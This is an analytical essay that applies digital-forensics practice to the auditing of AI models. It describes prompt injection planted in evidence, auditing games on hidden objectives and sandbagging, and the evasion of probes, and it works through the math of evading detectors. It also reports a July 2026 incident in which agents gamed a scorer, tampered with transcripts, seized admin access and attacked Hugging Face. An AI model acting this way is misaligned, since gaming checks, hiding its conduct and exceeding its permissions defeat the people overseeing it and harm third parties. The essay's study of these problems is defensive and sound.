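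Six failures in, say, 20,000 scenarios is a rate of 0.03%. Such a low rate is reassuring if data are corrupted by accident, but much less so if a suspect chooses the data, because a suspect who knows about one of the failures can cause it every time.

The next well-known case involved Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose software extracts and indexes data from phones. Pfefferkorn (2021), in *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack*, reports that more than 2,000 US law enforcement agencies have such tools. In April 2021, the creator of the messaging app Signal announced that data on a phone could be used to take over the computer examining it and alter Cellebrite's reports, including those on phones examined earlier.

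Within days, Cellebrite sent its customers an update that limited which of its products could perform one type of iPhone extraction. One customer said the update reduced the attack surface but did not fix the vulnerability. Cellebrite said it had found no case of anyone exploiting the vulnerability in real use, but did not explain how it had checked.

Pfefferkorn, who has done consulting work for Signal, expected the disclosure to overturn few convictions, if any. A defence lawyer in West Virginia had already asked for a new trial, but showing that a tool can produce false reports isn't evidence that it produced one in a particular case. Prosecutors could also repeat the extraction with another company's tool and compare the results, provided they still had access to the same phone or an untouched copy of its data.

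The most recent case concerns language models, which examiners now use to search and summarise evidence. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that these models receive both instructions and data as text through the same channel. If a note in a suspect's files says that a photo is irrelevant, a human will treat it as a claim to check, but a model may follow it as an instruction. In three demonstrations, text planted in the evidence changed a model's finding, made it write a false error report to the examiner's computer, and made it contact an outside server, which could have alerted the suspect.

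Each reported demonstration was a single run with a small open model. In further tests, larger models fell for the planted text less often, and many attempts failed because the model never found the text. The model also needed the examiner's permission to write files and contact a server. But in the third demonstration, the model considered that it might be under attack and complied anyway, so an examiner can't rely on a model to refuse when it suspects an attack.

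Breitinger and colleagues propose several defences:

- Give the model only the permissions it needs, and isolate the workstation from the network.
- Mark everything that comes from the case as untrusted data.
- Before processing any evidence, use a harmless test instruction to find out whether planted text can steer the system.
- Let the model see the original evidence and not just a tool's description of it.

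The researchers tested only the last of these defenses. The planted text in the first demonstration made a false claim about two photographs, which the model could not view. When the researchers gave it a way to view them, it reported that the text contradicted the pictures. This cross-view comparison worked for one of the two models they tried. They also cite earlier work in which marking untrusted data cut the success rate of such attacks from over 50% to below 2%, although an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme may be able to imitate it. Limiting the model's permissions protects the workstation, but planted text can still mislead the model, so they recommend treating its output as a hypothesis to verify.

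AI auditors have the same problem whenever one language model reads what another has written. The investigating agents described below do this constantly, and the model under audit controls much of what they read, so the defences against planted instructions seem to carry over almost unchanged. Activations are safer to load than most files because they are lists of numbers with a fixed length and a known format. The code that loads them can fail in far fewer ways than a program that opens dozens of kinds of file. But loading the numbers safely doesn't ensure that a probe or a natural language autoencoder (NLA) interprets them correctly.

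### Tool testing and its limits

The main public effort to check forensic software is NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing Program (CFTT). For each type of tool, the program specifies what the tool should do, then develops test procedures, criteria and data with known contents. Toolmakers can use the results to improve their products. NIST (2022) reports that tests of more than 250 widely used tools found mostly minor anomalies, but that it isn't feasible to test every combination of tool and evidence source.

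Passing such tests doesn't show that a tool can withstand an adversary. In *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results by Error Mitigation* (2018), the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body that writes guidelines for examiners, notes that tool testing concentrates on the situations a tool was designed for. It calls for additional testing or verification if someone has used anti-forensic tools.

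The guideline also explains why a published error rate can mislead. Random errors vary from one measurement to the next, while systematic errors occur whenever a certain condition is present. Software errors are mostly systematic. SWGDE's example is a faulty hashing program that gives the same hash to every file beginning with a dollar sign. A test on 100 ordinary files might not include any such file, so the program would appear perfect. Someone who knew about the fault could make sure every file began with a dollar sign.

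An error rate is also meaningful only for a stable population of cases. The success of deleted-file recovery, for example, depends on how scattered the pieces of a file are, which used to vary with the size of the drive and the habits of its owner. Then solid-state drives changed how computers store and clear data, and earlier rates no longer applied. SWGDE therefore advises against stating an error rate for file recovery. Error rates are still useful, because US courts consider them when deciding whether to admit expert testimony, and some techniques, such as hashing, have meaningful rates that are close to zero. SWGDE wants examiners to report error rates where they can, along with the likely sources of error and what they did about each.

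SWGDE sorts the errors of forensic tools into three types, and all three have counterparts in the evidence on NLAs:

| Type of error | Forensic example | Counterpart in an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | A search misses a relevant file | The explanation omits something the model represents |
| Inaccuracy | A tool reports 75 searches for a phrase when there was one | The explanation names a source that the text never mentioned |
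| Misinterpretation | An examiner misunderstands what a record means | An auditor assumes that a true explanation identifies the cause of a behaviour |

The population problem is worse for neural networks. Each new model is a new environment for the tool, so an error rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, or even for the same model after more training.

SWGDE recommends repeating an analysis with a second tool as one safeguard. Examiners can do this as often as they like, since working on a copy doesn't use up the evidence. The second tool should work differently from the first. Two tools that each miss 10% of the relevant files will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but they may both miss the same 10% if they share the code that causes the error. Examiners also need to interpret any disagreement, because two sound tools can make different copies of a failing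 drive, with different hashes, when they skip different amounts of data around the damaged areas.

In an interpretability audit, a behavioural test or a search of the training data is a stronger check than a second sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations, which is a weak one. NLAs deserve particular caution because researchers build them from copies of the model under study. A forensic examiner would hesitate to use a tool built from the suspect's software, even if it had performed well in tests.

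SWGDE also suggests spending less of the limited testing time on functions whose results an examiner can check by hand than on functions that affect the integrity of the evidence. By the same logic, auditors should focus on testing what their tools report about a model's reasoning, since they can often check claims about the input by reading it.

### How rarely researchers test tools against anti-forensics

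Wundram, Freiling and Moch (2013), in *Anti-forensics: The Next Step in Digital Forensics Tool Testing*, argued that tool tests should account for malicious adversaries. Few researchers have followed this up. Of the 123 anti-forensics papers that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, only 3 were aimed at developers who wanted to test their tools, while 109 were aimed at investigators. Schneider and colleagues contrast this with computer security, where attacking a system to strengthen it is normal.

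Reusing the research for testing is also difficult. Only 15 of the 45 software projects were public, and only five papers shared datasets. One of the datasets, a set of 20 disk images of cloud computers, is a useful model for a test set because researchers used it to measure how well anti-forensic techniques work against an examination. Toolmakers may do more testing in private, which a literature review would not detect, but examiners and courts couldn't check those results.

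### Early auditing games

Auditing games are the closest AI equivalent of a test set that includes anti-forensics. One team plants something in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Since the first team knows what it planted, it can score the second.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, four teams investigated the chocolate-loving model for concerning behaviour. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered its hidden objective, which was to please reward models. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, and it did not find the objective.

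One team's failure is only weak evidence for the value of white-box access, though it is often cited as support. If exactly one of the four teams had been bound to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. That team also lacked the training data, which probably mattered a great deal, since an AI auditor without the data rarely uncovered the motive of a version of this model, even with NLAs.

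In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a game about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. A red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify them with ten detection methods, including examining outputs, probing activations and giving the models further training. The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Probes were more promising, but not dependable.

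Further training was the most successful way to bring out the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to a developer who only needs to know what a model can do, because the training reveals the ability whether or not the model was hiding it.

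*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One model answered as if the user were of a particular sex, but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. An AI auditor then used various tools to try to guess the secret. Writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue generally worked best, although tools that read activations also helped in some cases.

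The results of these three games are hard to compare because the hidden properties, investigators and tools all differed. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, since people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (2026) addresses both problems by using many models and an AI investigator. Its researchers, most of them from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, planted 14 behaviours in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else's normally, appear only in certain contexts.

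The team planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations that showed it and others on documents that described it. At first, many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team used two kinds of further training, one more effective than the other, to make them less likely to disclose it. Combining the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of further training gives 56 models.

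The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end of each investigation, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

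| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
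| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods, in which a helper model writes a wide range of prompts and collects the answers. The same methods gave no benefit when the agent had to write the prompts itself. In two thirds of the investigations where the agent could give the model plain text to continue but had no helper, it never tried. Much of the gain therefore came from automating a tedious job. The term "black-box" is slightly misleading, since an outsider with an ordinary chat window usually can't write the beginning of a model's reply or switch off the chat format.

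White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned the behaviour from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The stronger training made most of the tools less useful. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its investigations of the easiest group but only 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations before the stronger training. For that hardest group, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall led because of its results on the models that had learned from documents. With it, the agent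 found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations in those two groups, but in an average of only about 31% in the other two.

### Why useful evidence didn't always help

A tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Summaries from Petri described another model as growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

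Tools could also divert the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. This helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With Petri, the agent correctly identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without it, but identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

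Steering towards honesty did the most damage. It often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. The student who flagged a clean disk because of odd log entries was misled in a similar way, but here the auditor's own tool produced the misleading evidence.

Interpretability tools clearly helped in some cases. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias once in 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 times with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words. The autoencoder revealed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools did slightly better than the oracles, with 15 successes each.

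The model in this example was one of the 12, out of 56, that the researchers used to develop their tools. All 12 came from the groups with weaker training against confession. The tools may therefore have suited those groups better, which could partly explain why the tools did poorly on the other groups.

*AuditBench* shows that auditors can't assume a tool is useful just because it finds relevant features, but it doesn't settle whether they need white-box access. Its tools did not include NLAs, which did better than the alternatives on the chocolate-loving model, where the hidden motive was harder to infer from behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by current standards, and the researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of the same evidence.

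### What the games leave out

All of these games depend on model organisms, and a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. *AuditBench* acknowledges this limitation, since it planted each behaviour by narrow training, which tends to leave readable traces.

Natural misbehaviour could also be easier to find than planted behaviour. It usually has a cause in the training, such as a flawed reward, so someone who knows how developers trained the model might guess the behaviour. Some planted behaviours are arbitrary, such as a growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects, and an auditor has little reason to think of them. The gap between the easiest and hardest groups shows how much the planting method alone can affect the outcome. Since nobody knows which method best resembles natural misbehaviour, *AuditBench* recommends testing tools on many kinds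 of models.

Tests would be more useful if they included naturally occurring cases whose causes developers have since established. For example, Anthropic found badly translated training prompts while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who didn't know about this finding could investigate the early version of the model, and the developer could score the result. Such cases are scarcer than model organisms, and most are problems that someone managed to find, so they can supplement planted behaviours but not replace them.

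*AuditBench* also leaves out clean models, those with no planted behaviour, so its success rates can't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse one. Without that false-alarm rate, the rate at which an auditor misses planted behaviours means little. The agent also gets ten guesses, with no penalty if nine are wrong, whereas in a real audit someone would have to investigate all ten. The forensic tampering experiments included unaltered originals, and UK AISI's game included honest models, which is how its researchers noticed that further training could cause false alarms.

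The games also seldom include an adaptive adversary. *AuditBench* trained its models to resist questions about their behaviour, but not to evade sparse autoencoders or activation oracles. None of the models changed in response to one audit before facing the next. UK AISI's game came closer because its red team tried to make underperformance hard to detect. But a team of people working for a limited time is a weaker adversary than a training process that repeatedly rewards a model for passing the same check.

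Researchers could test for this by giving the red team the detection tools and letting it revise its models over several rounds. A tool's success rate after each round would be more informative than a single figure. Auditors could reasonably rely more on a tool whose rate fell from 60% to 55% over five rounds than on one whose rate fell from 80% to 10%. The drawback is that the red team would finish with a model that evades the tools and a record of how it was made, so researchers would have to decide how much to publish.

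### Publishing or withholding audit methods

The strongest reason to publish is that scrutiny leads to repairs. Fixes or mitigations followed the disclosures of 2007 and 2021, even though Guidance Software had insisted that the problems were minor. Lyle and colleagues recommend that every forensic technique undergo peer review, formal testing or an analysis of its error rate. Much of this happens informally, when examiners try out each other's methods and report problems in blogs and videos, which they can do only if the methods are public.

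Fairness is another reason. Pfefferkorn argues that people facing prison because of a program's output should be able to challenge the program. Vendors often resist. The maker of TrueAllele, which analyses DNA samples, fought to keep its source code from defence lawyers, arguing that it was a trade secret. AI audits raise a similar concern, although usually nobody is on trial. A developer that audits its own model has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't judge a reassuring report without knowing what the auditors did.

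However, an adversary can study a published method. Breitinger and colleagues note that a commercial forensic product gives all its customers the same built-in prompts. An adversary can therefore buy a copy and practise against it outside a real investigation, provided it is the same version the investigators use. Similarly, someone published a way to evade Klister, an early tool for finding hidden Windows processes.

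AI auditors have an additional reason to favour secrecy, because the public text used to train language models can include papers about audits. Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research when it suspected a test, presumably because it had learned about the organisation in training. This is only weak evidence that publishing technical details helps a model hide its internals, because recognising an evaluator is much easier than evading a probe. It is better evidence that published test scenarios lose their value.

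Security researchers usually handle this conflict through responsible disclosure. They tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. Breitinger and colleagues followed this procedure with the developers of the tools they tested. Signal offered Cellebrite details of the flaws it had found only if Cellebrite disclosed the vulnerabilities it used to get into phones, which Pfefferkorn notes is not how disclosure normally works. Anti-forensics has no settled custom for handling the conflict. Schneider and colleagues found that only 4 of the 123 papers they reviewed explicitly discussed ethics, and they recommend responsible disclosure and small demonstrations instead of finished attack tools.

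It seems sensible for AI auditors to publish their general method, its error rates and the code, but to withhold specific items that an adversary could prepare for. These include the exact test prompts, the trained weights of some probes, a few model organisms, and the choice of tools for a particular audit. *AuditBench* is fully public, including its models and investigating agent, which makes it useful for comparing tools, but an auditor's final check should use unpublished models.

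Withholding only the choice of tools can already help. Suppose auditors publish ten methods and use three of them, picked at random, in each audit. An adversary that can evade six of the ten would escape all three with probability

(6/10) × (5/9) × (4/8) = 1/6.

If the model knew which three methods to expect, it would only have to evade those. The calculation optimistically assumes that the other four methods would always catch it. It also assumes that evading six methods doesn't make the model better at evading the rest, which is false if several probes read the same underlying representation.

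However, a method that works only while it is secret is fragile. Where they can, auditors should prefer tools that are hard to evade even for an adversary who knows how they work, such as the robust signatures for Windows process records. Keeping a detector secret from outsiders also achieves little if the developer uses it in training, because the model can adapt to it without reading about it.

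Auditors should show anything they withhold from the public to someone independent of the developer, so that someone else can find the errors in it. They also need a steady supply of new test material, because when an audit runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives a copy of every prompt.

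## Preserving evidence before it can be altered

Even a well-tested tool can mislead an auditor if someone altered the evidence beforehand. Forensic examiners routinely take precautions against this, but most work only if taken early.

### Protecting the original

The write blockers described earlier stop the examiner's own computer from altering a drive. AI auditors need this protection less, because running a model normally leaves its weights unchanged. But a test run can change other parts of the system, such as an AI agent's notes on past tasks or the documents it searches, so an auditor should copy these first and experiment on the copies.

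Examiners also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence, when they received it and what they did with it. If a drive was left in an unlocked office over a weekend, a court can see from the record that someone could have touched it, though not whether anyone did.

The order of collection matters too. RFC 3227, an internet guideline on collecting evidence, advises examiners to start with whatever will disappear soonest, so they copy working memory before disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order for AI systems, from most to least perishable:

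1. Activations and other temporary data in the memory of the AI chips.
2. The full text the model received, including its instructions and any retrieved documents.
3. Network traffic and tool requests in transit.
4. The working memory of the computers running the model.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The store of documents the model can search.
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory.
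8. Weights and checkpoints.
9. Training data and records of how the developer trained the model.

The first of these may vanish within a single request, and investigators can usually recover it only if recording equipment was in place before the incident. The last is the most stable and often the most useful for finding a cause, but usually the developer holds it. The people an incident harms first therefore tend to have the least access to the evidence that could explain it.

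### What a hash can and cannot prove

Suppose an auditor uses hashes to check that a developer releases the same model that the auditor examined:

| Time | Event | Hash of the weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Training ends | Nobody computes it |
| Monday, 15:00 | An employee secretly trains the model to favour one supplier | Nobody computes it |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The auditor receives the file | Begins 4f9a |
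| Friday, 16:00 | The developer releases the model | Begins 4f9a |

If the full hashes match, the released file is the one the auditor received on Tuesday. The match isn't evidence that the model was honest then, because the employee had already changed it.

A hash taken at 09:00 on Monday would have differed from Tuesday's, revealing the change but not its effect. It would not have revealed tampering with the training data a month earlier. A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so developers should also hash the training data, the configuration and each checkpoint as they create them.

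The hashes need protection too, since someone who can replace both a file and its recorded hash can make them match. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend signing the hashes of weights and datasets. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed the hash, but the holder may have been mistaken or dishonest.

A file's hash also changes when a developer modifies the file for ordinary reasons. Many developers compress a model for release by storing each weight with fewer bits, so the released file's hash doesn't match the original's. The auditor can examine the compressed version, or the developer can document the conversion precisely enough for someone else to repeat it and get the same file.

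Users of an online service can't hash the model's weights because they see only its answers, and the provider may update the model without telling them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and documents that produced it. They consider it a basic tool that the field lacks. Without it, an investigator may spend weeks testing a model that had nothing to do with the incident.

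### Logs that reveal tampering

A log grows all the time, so a single hash is not enough. A common solution is a hash chain, in which each new hash also depends on the previous one:

*c*ᵢ = hash(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the new log entry. Changing entry 300 changes *c*₃₀₀ and every later value, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice.

An intruder who controls the whole log can also recompute the hash chain. The usual defence is to regularly send the latest hash to a separate system that the intruder can't reach. If that system receives a hash every ten minutes and the intruder gains control at 14:37, any change to entries from before 14:30 will be detectable, but the intruder could still rewrite the last seven minutes. Hashes can only reveal that something is wrong, so sending the entries as well allows examiners to restore what the intruder removed.

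If an entry was false when the system recorded it, a hash chain will preserve it as reliably as a true one. Examiners have to catch such entries by comparing the log with other records.

### Preparing to investigate and preventing tampering

Schneider and colleagues distinguish forensic readiness from preventing anti-forensics. Readiness means preparing before an incident so that a later investigation will have usable evidence, for example by keeping logs for a year instead of a month. Prevention means stopping someone from interfering with the evidence, for example by removing an agent's permission to edit the logs.

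An organisation can prevent tampering without preserving evidence, and it can also do the reverse. If an agent deletes a log but an untouched copy exists elsewhere, prevention has failed but investigators still have the evidence. If the organisation never kept a log, nobody can tamper with it, but investigators have no record to examine.

The law is beginning to require some readiness. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. They think getting developers to adopt such measures is harder than designing them, and they want readiness to be cheap and switched on by default.

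### Which records of a model to keep

In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that each stage of an AI system's life leaves behind. They compared 20 existing models of AI development and searched the literature for the records each step creates. For training, their list includes the base model, intermediate checkpoints, training settings, measurements of progress, and the code. Other stages leave partly processed data, version histories, and the results of earlier audits.

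Most of the stages in the list are deliberately unordered, so that investigators don't skip the later ones once they have found where the problem began. An auditor can also use the list to look for copies that the developer doesn't control. For example, a company that sold a dataset may still have the original, which the auditor could compare with the developer's version.

Checkpoints let an auditor compare a model with its earlier versions, as described in the section on disks. Records of rewards are at least as important for detecting concealment, because they can show whether the result of an inspection ever influenced training, which an auditor can't reliably infer from the finished model. An auditor can reconstruct this only if the developer keeps the code that calculated the rewards, the scores it gave and the outputs it scored.

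Storing activations is far more expensive than storing text. The open model Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers in each layer. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 1.3 megabytes for a single token:

| Stored record | One transcript of 3 million tokens | 1,300 such transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, at about 4 bytes per token | 12 megabytes | 16 gigabytes |
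| Activations from one layer | 49 gigabytes | 64 terabytes |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 3.9 terabytes | 5.1 petabytes |

Keeping everything is impractical for a service with millions of users. It takes less storage to keep only the text and the weights, and recompute the activations when needed. The auditor feeds the recorded text back through the model, so the model doesn't need to choose the same words again. If the text is complete and the weights are the same, the recomputed activations will have only tiny numerical differences from the originals.

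Developers could also save only their probes' readings, which take little space, but then nobody could apply a better tool to the same activations later. A reasonable compromise would be to store full activations for a small random sample of ordinary use and for any run that a monitor flags.

### Keeping some detectors out of training

A detector can lose its value as evidence even if all the records are intact. Suppose a developer trains a model to lower the reading of a deception probe, *w*·*h* + *b*. The smallest change to the activations *h* that lowers this reading by *δ* is

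Δ*h* = −*δw* / ‖*w*‖².

This moves the activations directly away from what the probe measures, and the formula has no term for deception. Training might lower the reading by making the model more honest or by moving its representation of deception to where the probe can't detect it. The auditor can no longer tell from a low reading which has happened.

Repeated testing can cause the same problem even if the developer never trains directly on the probe. Suppose a detector catches 90% of models with a certain hidden aim, and a flawed reward gives every new version of a model that aim. If the developer retrains the model until it passes, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance of a pass within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developer should instead use the first failure to find and fix the flawed reward. Auditors should ask how many versions failed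 before the one they received, and what the developer changed each time.

To address this problem, Taylor and colleagues propose keeping the most informative and fragile evidence out of training. A developer could use some detectors during training and reserve others for the final audit. Suppose both groups flag 20% of test conversations before training. If both flag 2% afterwards, the model has probably improved. If the training detectors flag 2% but the reserved detectors still flag 18%, the model has probably learned to evade the training detectors.

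This works only if the two groups don't depend on the same representation. The reserved detectors also stop being independent if staff keep checking them and adjusting the training in response. A chain of custody that records each use of a detector, and any decision that followed, could help.

Developers still have serious reasons to train on internal signals. Training on outputs alone rewards a model for appearing to behave well, so it can't correct misconduct that leaves no sign in the output, whereas training with a detector that reads the model's internals might. A model also needs some representation of what it is doing, and if hiding that representation from a good set of detectors is harder than behaving well, training may produce better behaviour. Developers could make hiding harder by retraining the detectors as the model changes. A developer that refuses to act on what its best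 tools reveal could release a worse model in exchange for a more reliable audit.

The disagreement is largely about whether training more easily changes a model's conduct or hides it, and the answer may differ between behaviours. Researchers could investigate this by training model organisms against some detectors, then checking with other detectors and behavioural tests whether the planted behaviour remains. Until researchers have good evidence that the conduct changes, it seems safer to use interpretability to find faulty training data and rewards, as Anthropic did with the badly translated prompts. That still puts some pressure on the detectors, but much less than rewarding the model based on their readings.

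### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested how reliable a developer's records remain when AI agents have an incentive to change them. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit specified weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

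OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They describe their findings in a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

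Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, so they also looked for ways to tamper with the transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering. Wherever Wijk and colleagues saw a stated motive, it was to fool the scorer, not a human.

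A great deal of evidence survived:

- A copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in them for the action that sent each message. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, and none recorded the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

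About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained altered passages. They found at least 96 such transcripts with an AI classifier, which they know missed some cases. All the alterations they saw were small tests and easy to spot. More ambitious tampering might have left no trace in a transcript, but the researchers would then have expected to find some cases of intermediate severity, and they found none. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't rule out that a few agents went straight from small tests to tampering that left no trace.

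Some agents realised that they could edit or delete log files in their own workspace, but correctly concluded that these weren't the authoritative record. Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which an agent successfully edited its transcript log afterwards. It also helped the investigators that the agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, because this let them compare what the agents planned with what the transcripts recorded.

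The message board is less certain evidence. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that hosted it, which would have made it relatively easy to edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the copy, but they can't rule it out. A hash taken on 20 July could only reveal changes made after that date. Regular copies stored on a separate system would have helped the investigators check for earlier ones.

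About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model, and the investigators could neither query it nor examine its internals. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators' main sources were all text. Locking the model away was a reasonable precaution and preserved the weights, but investigators could learn more if developers let approved outsiders run such a model on an isolated computer and record its activations.

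Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and another failed to make clear that an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators found no specific evidence that the agents had deliberately deceived them, but doubt that they would have noticed. By the standards of forensic tool testing, they should have had a second, independent reader, ideally a model from another developer.

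### Securing the tools that record and display AI activity

METR returned to the subject in October 2026 with *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), which observes that AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in written reasoning and logs, which made them much easier to notice. In one case at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

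Rein warns that observability, the ability to see what an AI system is doing, is useful only if the system can't interfere with it. He argues that developers who treat an AI system as a potential adversary should regard its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and the software that records and displays them as security-critical infrastructure.

The Cellebrite case, in which a phone's contents could alter the examiner's reports, is a good reason to include the display software. A transcript viewer interprets text that an AI agent wrote. If the viewer has a flaw, it may display a complete and accurate log in a misleading way.

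Treating these tools as critical means spending more on them. Developers would need to test them against hostile input, limit who and what can change them, and monitor them for interference. These precautions are reasonable even for software that engineers built to debug their own programs, because the agents in July had already tried to tamper with their records. Waiting for an attempt to succeed would be risky, because a successful one might not leave enough evidence for anyone to notice.

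### What investigators can conclude at each level of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise AI forensics by what the investigator can access. They place grey-box access between white-box and black-box access. It includes logs, prompts, searchable documents and records of an agent's actions, but not the weights or training data. A company that uses another company's model usually has this kind of access.

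The paper illustrates the three levels with an invented case, in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction.

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer (white-box) | Weights, training data, settings | Poisoned training examples caused the steering | High |
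| Financial firm (grey-box) | Logs, prompts, documents, tool requests | A planted document alone doesn't explain it | Medium |
| Regulator (black-box) | Outputs, and whatever the others provide | The assistant's behaviour was systematically harmful, cause unclear | Low |

By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has already updated the model. The regulator can build a substitute that imitates the original's answers, but a finding about the substitute may not be true of the original.

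Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that many white-box techniques are approximate and hard for others to reproduce, so their results are indications rather than proof. They also describe their procedure as a first scaffold, not yet evaluated on a range of real investigations. Ranking confidence by access fails to account for the investigator's interests. In their example, the company that trained the model has the best evidence but could be liable for the harm, so a regulator would want to repeat its analysis before relying on it.

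### How much access auditors need

METR's own view is that investigators of a serious incident need a lot of access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR asks for, and the July investigation met only part of it:

| What METR asks for | What the July investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
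| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The first batch of transcripts was also much smaller, at about 285, and OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a broader set after the investigators pointed out the limits of the first. The broader set made their report much more complete, but they relied on OpenAI's goodwill to get it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version, although the investigators could say whether they considered a removal important.

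*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) criticises these arrangements, noting that in the only outside investigation, three people worked for six days on seven agreed questions. California's law on advanced AI didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly.

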